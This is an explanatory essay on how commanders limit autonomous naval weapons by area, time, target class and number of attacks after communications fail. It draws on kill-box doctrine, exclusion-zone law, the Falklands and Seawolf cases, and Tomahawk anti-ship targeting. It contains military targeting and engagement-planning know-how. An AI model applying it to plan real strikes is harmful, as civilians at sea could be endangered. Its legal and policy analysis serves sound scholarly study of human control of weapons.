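# Limits on area, time and target class for autonomous weapons at sea

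## What does it mean to bound an autonomous engagement at sea?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. The US Navy fielded a few during the Cold War, and Ukraine's success with drone boats in the Black Sea has since drawn the Navy's attention to small, armed, uncrewed craft. These craft may have to operate out of radio contact, where a commander can restrain them only through limits set beforehand. Bounding an engagement means deciding in advance where the weapon may attack, for how long, and what kinds of target.

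Suppose, using invented numbers, that a commander sends an armed vessel with no crew to a square of sea 20 nautical miles on a side and 400 nautical miles from port (a nautical mile is 1,852 metres). At 10 knots, or 10 nautical miles per hour, the passage takes 40 hours. The order permits the vessel to attack amphibious landing ships, which put troops and vehicles ashore, inside the square for 72 hours after it arrives. Thirty hours after leaving port, the vessel loses its communications link, but it continues to the square and starts to search. If it then attacks a ship, no person will have selected that ship, and nobody will have been able to call off the attack for at least the preceding 10 hours. If it attacks just before the order expires, that period will be nearly 82 hours.

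### Uncrewed and autonomous

An uncrewed surface vessel travels on the water with no one aboard, and an uncrewed underwater vehicle does the same below it. Having no crew does not make either of them autonomous. Ukraine's Magura V5 is a small boat with a 300-kilogram warhead. The defence analyst Bryan Clark, in *Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics*, thinks it likely that groups of Maguras navigate on their own to a point near the target, where operators take over and steer the attack remotely using the boats' video feeds. On that account, a person still chooses which ship to attack. A loitering munition is a weapon, usually a flying one, that searches an area and destroys itself in attacking something it finds there.

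Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). A human chooses a target, or a specific group of targets, before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its targets after a human activates it. If a crew fires a homing torpedo at a submarine it has already chosen, the torpedo is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

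*Autonomous weapons* (2022), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a weapon that starts a strike by itself when its sensor data fit a generalized target profile, a set of readings that stands for a kind of object. The person who switched it on therefore doesn't know the specific target, or the timing and location of the resulting force (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2020). Limits set in advance reduce this uncertainty without removing it, and a weapon with such limits still counts as autonomous. The UN expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), explicitly covers systems whose target parameters a human operator has set.

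### Why the link fails, and what is left

Distance is the plainest cause. Ships' short-range radios work roughly along a straight line, so the Earth's curvature limits their range. A standard approximation gives the range in kilometres as 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A drone boat with a 4-metre mast and a ship with a 25-metre mast can reach each other at up to about 29 kilometres, or 16 nautical miles. The patrol square in the example is 400 nautical miles from port, and at that distance a fast link generally needs a relay, usually a satellite. The link then depends on the satellite service and on a small antenna that waves or gunfire can break.

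Jamming overwhelms a receiver with noise on the same frequency as the signal. Clark describes Russian forces jamming both GPS and Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's boats use, around the Kerch Strait. Losing GPS is a separate problem from losing contact, because a vessel out of contact can stay inside its permitted area only while it can still work out its own position. Clark expects that in a war over Taiwan, jamming would probably cut drones off from operators ashore, though the drones could still pass data to one another over short-range radio. That local network would help them avoid all striking the same ship, but it would not bring a human back into the decision unless a crewed vessel or aircraft were part of it.

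Sea water absorbs radio waves within a short distance, GPS does not work under water, and the alternatives have limited range. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these difficulties and adds that a navy may not want a communication link at all. Silence helps a craft stay hidden and gives an enemy fewer openings to jam it or take it over, but it also prevents the owner from checking on the craft or sending it new orders. When a commander chooses silence, the limits set in advance are the only control from the moment of launch.

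Once contact has gone, the vessel's programming can do one of three things.

An autonomous vessel can abort its mission when it is jammed. This protects bystanders best, but it also gives the enemy an easy defence, because a jammer would be enough to send a whole flotilla home.

An autonomous weapon can continue against a target that a person chose before the communications link failed. A person has still selected the target in that case, and the main danger is that the weapon reaches a different ship from the one the operator saw.

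The weapon can instead search for a new target, as in the example. Limits on area, time and class matter most in this case because no human has chosen a particular ship to attack. The 2012 version of US directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, required a weapon that could not finish an engagement in the intended time to either stop or seek further input from an operator, as quoted by CNAS. A weapon without a communications link cannot seek that input, so under this rule it must stop.

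### Three limits and two companions

An area limit is the stretch of sea, with any height or depth bounds, inside which the weapon may attack. Military doctrine has a related device, the kill box, whose main purpose is to coordinate attacks. A time limit is the period during which the weapon may attack. If an order permits attacks for 72 hours "after arrival" and bad weather delays the vessel by a day, the period starts and ends a day late, so it covers a day that the commander never considered. Setting the expiry by date and clock time prevents this.

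The target class is the category of object that the commander authorizes the weapon to attack, such as landing ships. The weapon itself acts on a target profile, which is a set of features its sensors can measure, such as length, outline, heat or engine sound. Some classes are safer to authorize in advance than others. The ICRC (2026) has asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A landing ship meets that test, but a car ferry becomes a lawful target only through how its owners use it, which can change from one voyage to the next.

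A cap on the number of attacks limits how much the weapon may do within its permitted area, time and target class. The reason for having one is that machine errors repeat. If the target profile wrongly identifies one design of ferry as a landing ship, it will probably do the same for every ferry of that design that crosses the area. A cap of two would stop the armed vessel after its second attack. But the cap applies to each vessel separately, so ten vessels with the same software and the same cap could make the same mistake twenty times in total.

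A limit also needs a fallback action, which is what the weapon does on reaching the limit: go home, disarm, shut down, or sink itself. Without one, a time limit that works as intended can still leave an armed vessel drifting in a shipping lane. A good order also specifies a fallback for failures, such as the loss of GPS, that make it impossible to tell whether the vessel has reached a limit.

The UN draft of December 2025 lists much the same limits: types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It also mentions deactivation or self-neutralization. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states weakened the text before adopting a final version in September 2026.

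Put together, the limits form a single test. The weapon may attack a contact only if

- the contact lies inside the area, and
- the time falls between the start and the expiry, and
- the sensor readings fit the profile, and
- the number of attacks so far is below the cap.

Every condition has to hold, so each added limit can only shrink the set of permitted attacks. But the vessel's computer checks these conditions using estimates of position, time and a ship's identity, and a wrong estimate can satisfy them as easily as a right one.

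### Software, physics and orders

Software, physical constraints and human orders can each enforce a limit. Software compares a position with a stored boundary, or a clock with an expiry time. Physical constraints stop a weapon that has run out of fuel or range. Human orders govern what people do around the weapon. CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine of 1979 that released a homing torpedo, relied on all three, to judge by the description in CNAS. Its anchor held it in one place, and its engagement logic ignored surface ships and responded to one type of acoustic signature. Friendly submarines would have kept clear because their commanders knew where the minefields were.

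Software limits are the most exact, but their failures are the hardest to notice, because a vessel relying on a false position can cross its boundary without any sign of a fault.

A fuel limit is harder to defeat by deception, but it bounds area poorly. LOCAAS, a loitering munition that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could fly out 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. Against closer targets it had more fuel left to search a larger area. Because fuel limits travel and search combined, the area at risk depends on where the launch takes place. For craft with long endurance, the physical limit hardly matters. Sea Hunter, a 130-tonne uncrewed prototype built for the US military, can roam for up to 70 days by Clark's account. If such a vessel were given the order in the example, it would have about 65 days of endurance left when the order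 expired.

Commanders can use orders to set the launch point, the fuel load and the movements of friendly ships. Once the communications link is down, an order can affect what happens aboard the vessel only if someone has already built it into the programming.

### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of armed conflict, applies to all of this, and three of its rules matter most:

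- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to minimize civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break these rules.

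Losing the communications link affects the duty to cancel an attack more than any other duty. The duty to cancel also makes it important to establish when an "attack" starts, and both views on this raise difficulties. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger. If so, a 72-hour patrol is one attack lasting at least 72 hours, and the commander's assumptions about who is in the area have to stay true throughout. The rival view is that the attack starts when the weapon detects or selects a target, but in the example no human is in contact with the weapon at that moment.

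The same authors sort the means of human control into limits on the weapon's use, measures that shape its surroundings (keeping civilians out, for instance), and supervision while it operates, which is lost if the communications link breaks. They doubt that limits on the weapon alone can secure compliance with the law, and they think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. Most of the sea is empty, and a naval planner might therefore count it as such a setting, but UNIDIR argues that the parts worth fighting over tend to be crowded, such as the Red Sea and the disputed waters of the South and East China Seas.

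### Minutes and days

How much can change before the weapon strikes depends first on how long it can stay out. In the table below, the figures marked "assumed" are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular weapon. The last column shows how far a ship travels in the same time at an assumed 15 knots.

| System | Time it can operate | Basis | Distance a 15-knot ship covers |
|---|---|---|---|
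| Anti-ship cruise missile | 30 minutes | Assumed: 250 nautical miles at 500 knots | 7.5 nautical miles |
| Loitering munition | 2 hours | Assumed | 30 nautical miles |
| Battery-powered underwater vehicle | 2 days | Assumed | 720 nautical miles |
| Large uncrewed surface vessel (Sea Hunter) | Up to 70 days | Clark | 25,200 nautical miles |
| Solar- or sail-powered surface craft | Months | Clark | Beyond any useful figure |

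In half an hour, ships may move a few miles from where the commander last knew them to be. The likely mistake is hitting the wrong ship among those that were already nearby, and a better sensor or a smaller area can reduce that risk. Human supervision may be impractical over such short periods. For example, Work describes a dispenser that releases 40 small anti-armour munitions, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds. Having a human check every one would take 40 operators.

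Over days, the commander's picture of the area goes out of date. A 15-knot ship can cross the 20-mile square in 80 minutes, so after three days nearly all the ships in it may have arrived since the commander signed the order. The vessel's sensors also cannot detect that the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. UNIDIR raised this concern about underwater weapons built to lie in wait for long periods, because strategies may shift or the war may end while the weapon is still under its old instructions.

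The Pentagon had similar worries about LOCAAS, a much smaller weapon. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS it never entered service because defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link would have solved the problem but added cost and new vulnerabilities. The square in the example covers more than eight times the area that LOCAAS could search at full range. Ships are far more thinly spread than vehicles on land, so comparing area alone exaggerates the difference, but the example's 72-hour duration is harder to discount.

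## What does an area limit authorize, and whom does it protect?

The 20-mile square sets where the armed vessel may attack, but does not by itself authorize the vessel to attack everything there. American targeting doctrine and the law of naval warfare both require an attacker to identify a target even inside such a boundary. A boundary can reduce the coordination one's own forces need, and it can warn others to stay away, but the warning protects only people who know about the boundary and can keep clear.

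### The kill box

In military doctrine, a kill box is a three-dimensional area where attacks can proceed faster because the coordination is settled beforehand. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) reports that planners in South Korea and West Germany drew the first ones in the late 1970s for bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) reports that the boxes used in the 1991 Gulf War were 30 nautical miles long and somewhat less wide. (A box half a degree wide measures about 25 nautical miles across at Baghdad's latitude, because lines of longitude converge away from the equator.) Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US air planners began dividing each box into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles. The square in the example would fill four keypads.

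The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. A component commander, who leads the air, land or maritime part of a joint force, establishes the box after consulting the other commanders it affects. Under *JP 3-09*, the US joint doctrine on fire support, this is the "supported" commander, whose operation the others are assisting.
2. The commander's staff fix the boundaries by reference grid, terrain, coordinates or a radius from a point. They also set the altitudes, the effective time and the duration. In a "blue" box only aircraft attack. In a "purple" box artillery fires too, so planners usually restrict the aircraft's altitude to keep them clear of the shells.
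3. Headquarters publishes the box, preferably in the airspace control order, which informs aircrews and artillery units how the force is using the airspace.
4. The box opens. In Iraq in 2003, this meant that ground forces stopped firing artillery into it above an agreed altitude. Forces could use a box that was not open for any kind of activity.
5. Commanders adjust the box as the battle changes, and staff at every level keep track of its status. A US military test in 2021 confirmed that they still had to do this tracking by hand.

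The detailed instructions are in ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), a manual whose distribution the US military restricts.

Once the box is open, aircraft may attack surface targets inside it without coordinating further with the commander who set it up. They also don't need terminal attack control, in which a controller clears each aircraft to release its weapons.

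Under *JP 3-09*, attacks in a kill box must still comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, and designating one "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". The same caveat applies to a free-fire area. Both names suggest broader permission, "free-fire area" especially, and some participants in the reviews after the Iraq invasion wanted to drop the term "kill box" as too barbaric. Planners also keep a no-strike list of protected people and places, and *JP 3-09* warns that civilians may die if planners fail to turn that list into restrictions on where forces may fire.

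The common reading is therefore wrong about legal authority, though it has some basis in how commanders use kill boxes. After 2003, reviewers recommended sending aircraft to a kill box only if the aircraft were supposed to kill something there. A pilot who enters one expects to find targets, and that expectation could plausibly make misidentification more likely.

Kill box procedures developed around aircrews, who could look at a target before releasing a weapon. If an autonomous vessel replaces the aircraft, the commander gives up that human check as well as the call to coordinate the strike. The target profile is then the only way to tell a landing ship from a ferry. Friendly units receive the airspace control order and can stay out of the box, but a fishing crew does not, so the crew's safety depends on correct identification.

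### Exclusion zones

A state at war can warn outsiders by declaring an exclusion zone, a sea area that it tells ships to avoid. *Exclusion zones in the law of armed conflict at sea* (2016) describes the first zones, in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, as modest in size and defensive. But from the First World War onwards, states treated a vessel's presence in a zone as enough to expose it to attack.

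The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) rejects that practice. Experts and senior officials from 24 countries met between 1987 and 1994 to draft it, and the ICRC describes it as non-binding. Its rules on zones are in paragraphs 105 to 108:

- A state cannot escape its duties under IHL by declaring a zone (105).
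- A zone is an exceptional measure, and the same law applies inside it as outside. Its size, location and duration must not exceed what military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The state must publish the boundaries, the start, the duration and the restrictions, and must leave neutral ships a safe passage if the zone significantly blocks access to neutral ports (106).
- A ship that obeys one side's zone rules does not thereby commit a harmful act against the other side (107).
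- Warring states keep their customary right to control neutral ships in the immediate vicinity of naval operations (108).

Whether a ship is a lawful target therefore depends on what it is and what it is doing. Enemy warships are military objectives. Enemy merchant ships become military objectives if, for example, they carry troops, lay mines, gather intelligence, sail in a convoy with warships or resist an order to stop. The conditions for neutral merchant ships are similar, and often include a prior warning. Hospital ships, passenger vessels carrying only civilians and small coastal fishing boats are exempt from attack while they keep to their normal role, submit to inspection and stay out of the combatants' way. Crossing a zone's boundary is not a ground for attack under any of these rules.

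Several of the conditions are hard for a machine to check. If a neutral ship appears to be running a blockade, an attacker must first warn it and may attack only if the ship then intentionally and clearly refuses to stop. An uncrewed vessel could broadcast a warning without a link to its base, but it would then have to judge whether a ship that held its course was refusing, had failed to hear the warning or had lost its steering. Entering a zone may add to suspicion about a ship, but if there is doubt about an exempt vessel, the manual requires an attacker to presume that it is not contributing to military action.

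The manual's paragraphs on zones are not binding, but the rule they rest on has firmer support. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, report wide acceptance that distinction, proportionality and precautions bind states at sea as customary law. If attackers may strike only military objectives, declaring a zone cannot make a civilian ship inside it a lawful target.

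The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* says the newer Newport Manual restates the law of naval warfare as a practical guide for commanders and their staffs. One of the manual's co-authors, Kraska (2023), argues that the United States and its allies have little recent experience with this body of law and need to learn how each of them approaches its finer points. In a coalition that shares area orders, two navies could send weapons into the same area with different views of which merchant ships they may attack there.

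Schmitt and Goddard argue that it would be unlawful to have an unmanned craft watch a shipping lane used by both civilian and military ships and attack whatever passes, even if sinking a warship there would bring a large military advantage. They argue that it would also be unlawful to send a craft that cannot tell a warship from a civilian vessel into a port that both use. But using such a craft is not unlawful in itself. If a convoy of enemy warships and merchant ships is far out at sea, every ship in it is a lawful target, so the craft does not need to tell them apart.

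An area limit can partly substitute for identifying targets, provided that everything inside the area is a lawful target. The commander has to consider whether civilians are actually present at the time, even if they usually stay away.

Civilian crews cannot know that the square in the example exists, because it is stored only in the vessel's software and the commander's files. UNIDIR foresees interest in using autonomous weapons to patrol exclusion zones, where the software boundary could match a published one. Publishing the boundary would give civilian ships a chance to leave, but it would also show the enemy which waters to avoid or jam. A captain who missed the announcement would keep the same legal protection as before.

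### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Ten days later, Britain imposed a maritime exclusion zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles, directed at Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries. On 30 April, it widened the rule to cover any ship or aircraft inside the same zone without permission from London. British forces would now regard these as supporting the occupation, and therefore as hostile. The zone covered about 126,000 square nautical miles, more than 300 times the area of the square in the example.

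Taken literally, the announcement treated presence in the zone as proof of hostility, an inference the San Remo Manual later rejected. The ICRC mentions both sides' exclusion zones among the legal problems of that war.

On 2 May, the British submarine *Conqueror* torpedoed the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people. Critics objected that the cruiser was outside the zone and sailing away from the islands. Neither fact made the attack unlawful, because an enemy warship is a military objective inside or outside such a zone. Britain had also warned Argentina on 23 April that it would treat any warship threatening its forces as hostile, and that warning was not limited to the zone. The dispute was largely about what the zone had led Argentina and the public to expect.

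The zone did, however, limit where the submarine had permission to fire. British ministers changed the rules of engagement so that *Conqueror* could attack the cruiser outside it, and the navy sent the change by radio. An autonomous vessel programmed to attack only inside the zone, with no communications link, could not have received that message and would not have attacked the cruiser. A government that feared escalation might want that result. But the case shows that a software boundary can be stricter than the law, and that nobody can relax it once contact is lost.

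### Friendly submarines

Submarines complicate area limits because a submerged submarine cannot easily report its position, and a sonar operator may be unable to tell whose it is. Navies therefore use waterspace management, which divides the sea by area, depth and time between submarines and the forces that hunt them. These forces hold their fire against submerged contacts in water that headquarters has reserved for friendly submarines, but can attack much more readily where headquarters is confident that no friendly submarine is present.

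The reserved water may be a fixed lane, or it may be a "moving haven" that advances along a submarine's planned track at its planned speed. A moving haven closes off less sea at any one time, but it protects the submarine only while the submarine keeps close to schedule. For example, if the planned speed is 10 knots and the haven stretches from 50 nautical miles ahead of the planned position to 100 behind it, a submarine falls 10 nautical miles behind that position for each hour it is late, and is outside the haven once it is more than 10 hours late. A submarine that is a full day late is 240 nautical miles behind its planned position and 140 outside the haven.

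Historians usually attribute the loss of the US submarine *Seawolf* on 3 October 1944 to an American attack in protected water, though nobody aboard survived to confirm it. By the usual account, a Japanese submarine had just torpedoed the American escort ship *Shelton* near the island of Morotai. An American aircraft saw a submarine diving and bombed it in a lane where US forces were barred from attacking submarines. The escort ship *Richard M. Rowell* then joined the attack. *Seawolf* was about a day behind schedule, and the *Rowell*'s captain believed that no American submarine was nearby. His crew heard signals from the submarine but took them for an attempt to jam their sonar.

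On this account, the boundary was in the right place and the attackers knew about it. But the reporting of *Seawolf*'s delay failed, so they had a false belief about who was in the lane. The loss of the *Shelton* made that belief easier to act on, since an enemy submarine really was close by. The signals from below could have corrected the mistake, but the crew interpreted them to fit what they already believed.

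An autonomous vessel programmed never to attack in the lane would have spared *Seawolf*, but it would also have spared a Japanese submarine there. A vessel programmed with a moving haven might have attacked *Seawolf*, as the *Rowell* did, because it would have calculated the haven from a schedule that *Seawolf* was no longer keeping. Fixed lanes are therefore safer for weapons out of contact, even though they close more water to attack and may give enemy submarines somewhere to hide.

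### What a machine-readable order would contain

The vessel in the example needs all of this as data that its software can check. The table lists the minimum contents of such an order and what happens to each item after the communications link fails.

| Item | What the order has to specify | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Coordinates and the reference system for them; whether the line applies to the weapon, the target or the point of impact | The line stays valid, though the vessel may misjudge its own position |
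| Depth and height | Upper and lower limits, such as surface ships only | Stays valid |
| Start and end | Dates and clock times in a single time standard | Stays valid while the vessel's clock is accurate |
| No-attack sub-areas | Neutral waters, hospital-ship areas, submarine lanes | Fixed areas stay valid; areas added later are missing |
| Known friendly movements | Tracks, speeds, margins for delay and the time of the last report | Goes stale first, sometimes within hours |

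The data that define an area limit can stay valid after the reason for the limit has disappeared. If a neutral convoy diverts through an authorized square, the square's coordinates will not change, but the commander might no longer want to authorize attacks there.

No-attack sub-areas need particular care. During the Falklands war, the two sides agreed on a patch of sea about 20 nautical miles across, north of the islands, where hospital ships could wait and exchange wounded. If two governments set up such an area after an autonomous vessel has lost contact, the vessel will have no record of it. It will also have no record of any safe-conduct agreement made after that point to exempt a particular ship from attack.

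Under *JP 3-09*, a no-fire area bars the effects of weapons as well as their firing. A no-attack sub-area at sea would therefore need a margin around it, in case a torpedo misses its target and runs on into the sub-area. The doctrine allows two exceptions: headquarters may approve a particular mission, and a unit attacked from inside the area may use the minimum force needed to defend itself. An autonomous vessel cannot get approval while it is out of contact. With no crew aboard, a commander could remove the self-defence exception and risk only the vessel.

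The vessel's information about friendly movements goes out of date fastest because friendly forces keep receiving orders that the vessel does not. A submarine 20 nautical miles outside the square, moving at 10 knots, could enter it two hours after a change of plan. Fillman and DeFore report that US headquarters may have updated the airspace control order up to 12 times a day in the opening phase of past large-scale operations. At that rate, a vessel out of contact for 82 hours would miss about 41 updates.

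Keeping friendly forces out of the square until the order expires would be safer, since their headquarters can still reach most of them. But this might close 400 square nautical miles to friendly submarines for more than three days. If that is impractical, each entry for a friendly movement should carry its own expiry time. After that time, the software should not attack any submerged contact in the square, because a friendly submarine could be anywhere in it.

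The order is also useless if the vessel's software cannot read it, a problem US forces had with kill boxes. The first joint manual on kill boxes, published in 2005, assumed that command systems would adopt the new measure. The agency in charge of US military message formats created a code for it, "KILLBX", but the Air Force's main planning system stayed on an older format without that code. Reviewers discovered the gap only in 2020. By then, the 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual had given troops instructions that their digital systems could not carry out, and units had improvised local workarounds. The 2021 test produced a version that would work in the old format.

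People could work around a missing code because they knew what a kill box was for. An uncrewed vessel that skipped an unreadable no-attack area without reporting it would treat that area as open to attack. Its software should therefore reject the whole order if it cannot read every part, and do so before launch, while someone can still correct the mistake.

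## How does an area limit hold as the target moves and the weapon's position drifts?

Even if the vessel's software can read the whole order, the order still describes a fixed area of sea. A landing ship can leave the 20-mile square before the vessel arrives, and the vessel may not be where its computer calculates it is. The commander therefore has a reason to enlarge the area, because the target moves, and a reason to use less of it, because the vessel's position is uncertain.

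### The area of uncertainty

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports an enemy ship and then loses sight of it. The report is accurate to within a distance r, and the ship has a top speed of u. After t hours the ship has moved at most ut, so it is within r + ut of the reported position. On the open sea this region, called the area of uncertainty, is a circle with an area of π(r + ut)².

The radius grows at a constant rate, but the area grows faster each hour. If the report is exact (r = 0) and the ship can travel at 25 knots, the first hour adds about 2,000 square nautical miles and the eleventh adds about 41,000.

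The table assumes that the attacker has an exact position for a 25-knot ship 250 nautical miles away and immediately launches a weapon towards that position. The last column shows how much of the resulting circle a 20-mile square would cover if the commander centred it on the ship's original position.

| Weapon speed | Travel time | Radius of the circle | Area (square nautical miles) | Share covered by a 20-mile square |
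|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 knots | 30 minutes | 12.5 nautical miles | About 490 | 79% |
| 100 knots | 2.5 hours | 62.5 nautical miles | About 12,300 | 3% |
| 25 knots | 10 hours | 250 nautical miles | About 196,000 | 0.2% |

Cutting a weapon's speed to a fifth makes the circle 25 times as large. The estimate in the bottom row is also optimistic, because a 25-knot weapon can never catch a 25-knot ship steaming away from it.

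The square suits the fast missile fairly well, although a ship at its centre could cross the nearest edge in 24 minutes. The slowest weapon would find the target inside the square only by luck. The commander could authorize the whole circle instead, but the weapon would then be searching among nearly 200 other ships, assuming a density of one per 1,000 square nautical miles. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the user of an autonomous weapon needs reasonable certainty about its effects. A commander seems unlikely to have that certainty when the area covers 196,000 square nautical miles and the only sighting is ten hours old.

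Real sightings are not exact, so r matters too. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) imagined a task group that learns of an enemy ship 1,000 miles away, with a "circular error probable" of 100 miles. In its plan, a drone searches a circle whose radius is 100 miles plus the ship's speed times the age of the report, which is the formula above. If we assume the ship makes 25 knots and the drone arrives four hours after the report, the radius doubles to 200 miles and the area quadruples.

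A circular error probable is the radius that contains the true position only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction, a planner who wants 95% confidence in the starting circle needs a radius about 2.1 times as large, which more than quadruples the area.

The armed vessel in the running example could not hunt a ship this way. During the vessel's 40-hour passage, a 15-knot landing ship could travel 600 nautical miles, so the circle would cover about 1.1 million square nautical miles, roughly one and a half times the area of the Mediterranean. The 20-mile square makes sense only if the commander has another reason to expect landing ships there.

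### Routes, straits and harbour approaches

Geography and a ship's habits can narrow the area where it might be. Ten hours after a sighting, a ship with a top speed of 25 knots could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 250 nautical miles. If analysts know its heading to within 10 degrees either way, that area shrinks to a wedge of about 10,900 square nautical miles. If they know it will follow a route 10 nautical miles wide at between 20 and 25 knots, it must be in a strip 50 nautical miles long, with an area of 500 square nautical miles, or about a four-hundredth of the circle.

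An article in The Submarine Review, written when the US Navy was first putting Tomahawk missiles on submarines, shows how little information it can take to target a moving ship. A coast watcher sees an enemy cruiser leave port at high speed, heading north-west. A day later, seabed listening stations report a bearing on a fast warship that could be the same one. Two days later, a submarine further along that course hears a large, fast warship. The author argues that the submarine's captain could work out the cruiser's course and speed from the bearings and fire ahead of it, without knowing the range. Each new report narrows the area, but this depends on reports continuing to arrive and on the noise coming from the same cruiser.

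A strait can reduce the area further, because the attacker can wait for the ship to come. For example, a weapon could watch a band 2 nautical miles deep across a strait 10 nautical miles wide, an area of only 20 square nautical miles. If the strait is 250 nautical miles from the sighting and the ship will pass through it, travelling at between 15 and 25 knots, the ship will arrive between 10 and nearly 17 hours after the sighting. Most of the uncertainty about its position then becomes uncertainty about its arrival time. If the sailing time is unknown, the wait could last days, and a small area limit would be useful only with a long time limit.

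The area can be smaller still in a harbour approach, where large ships may have to use a single dredged channel. But ferries, tankers and pilot boats also use that channel. Civilian ships are often most concentrated where an attacker can best predict a warship's position, so a tight boundary there is a poor guide to what the weapon will meet. Schmitt and Goddard object to sending a craft that cannot tell warships from civilian vessels into a shared port, and their objection applies however small the authorized area is.

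### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy introduced an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, a subsonic cruise missile now known for attacks on land targets, on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines a year later. The crew fired it along a bearing towards the target's estimated position. According to CNAS, if the missile found nothing there, it flew a radar search pattern over the area of uncertainty, which covered everywhere the ship could have reached at maximum speed since launch.

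According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile began weaving from side to side some distance before the target's expected position. A passive receiver picked up enemy radar emissions, and the missile's own radar then locked on to a target. The search used fuel. *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, puts the missile's maximum flight at 450 nautical miles and its effective range at about 250, and attributes the difference to the search pattern. If the radar swept a path 20 nautical miles wide (an assumed figure), the remaining 200 nautical miles of flight could cover up to 4,000 square nautical miles.

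Whether the missile could sweep a large enough area depended on the age of the sighting. Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark* describes the Navy's trials of a system that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and listening networks into ship tracks. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive, and sensors updated them at most twice an hour. If a ship moves at 25 knots and the missile flies for half an hour, the ship could be anywhere within about 490 square nautical miles when the missile arrives, even with no reporting delay. A 20-minute delay increases that area to about 1,360 square nautical miles, and an hour's delay increases it to about 4,400, slightly more than the missile could sweep on the assumption above.

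Hess and Holland note that the sensors also did not report all the other ships near the target, any of which could have drawn the missile away by accident. A crew can plan a missile's path around a merchant ship only if it knows the ship is there. The missile's search area was based on how far the target could have gone, without accounting for other ships that might be there.

Hatch, Luber and Walker, in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, are more positive about the same trials, which their laboratory helped design. They say simulated launches in the Mediterranean showed that such targeting was feasible. The two accounts are compatible if "feasible" means that operators could assemble useful tracks from scattered reports, which Hess and Holland also accept. But that does not mean the tracks were good enough to fire on with confidence. The US Congress's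 audit office, GAO, looked at the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978. In *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), it concluded that targeting beyond the horizon was seriously limited and that ship identification was among the weakest parts. It also criticized the testing as structured, highly dependent on the chosen scenario and without specific criteria for success.

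Naval Gazing gives the results of one simulation from the 1980s.

| Outcome | Missiles | Share of the 139 fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended target | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Hit none of these | 61 | 44% |

In the simulation the blog describes, half the missiles hit an enemy warship, which the blog calls "not a bad performance at all". But only about one in eight hit the intended target, and the Navy wanted 90% to do so. A commander who had authorized an attack on one particular ship would therefore judge the result differently from one who would accept a hit on any enemy warship. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. The blog does not identify the simulation or say how many neutral ships it included, so the figures cannot be applied to other seas.

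Even supporters of the missile worried about who should control it. An article in The Submarine Review argued against leaving the decision to the submarine's captain, partly because of the political consequences of attacking a poorly identified ship 200 miles away and the chance of hitting the wrong one. A headquarters ashore would have more information. An autonomous vessel out of contact has less than that captain, who could at least listen for messages.

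The anti-ship Tomahawk was never used in combat. A later U.S. Naval Institute history attributes its short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships at several hundred miles, and to how far a fast ship could move during the missile's flight. The Soviet threat was also receding, and the Navy had a use for the missiles against targets on land. Improved satellites eventually cut the reporting delay to seconds and covered neutral ships as well as hostile ones, but according to Hess and Holland, the Navy had converted most of the missiles by the time all the receiving equipment was in place.

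That improvement would help a missile with a half-hour flight much more than a vessel that takes 40 hours to reach its area. Fresh data shrink the circle of uncertainty until contact is lost, after which it grows again.

Missiles could also get better at searching. CIMSEC (2024), a naval affairs publication, describes missiles that cooperate to sweep the water around a warship's last known position, and counts it as an advantage that fleets could then fire on less information. The drawback for bystanders is that missiles that can search a larger area will also come across more ships that are not the target, and must recognize each one correctly.

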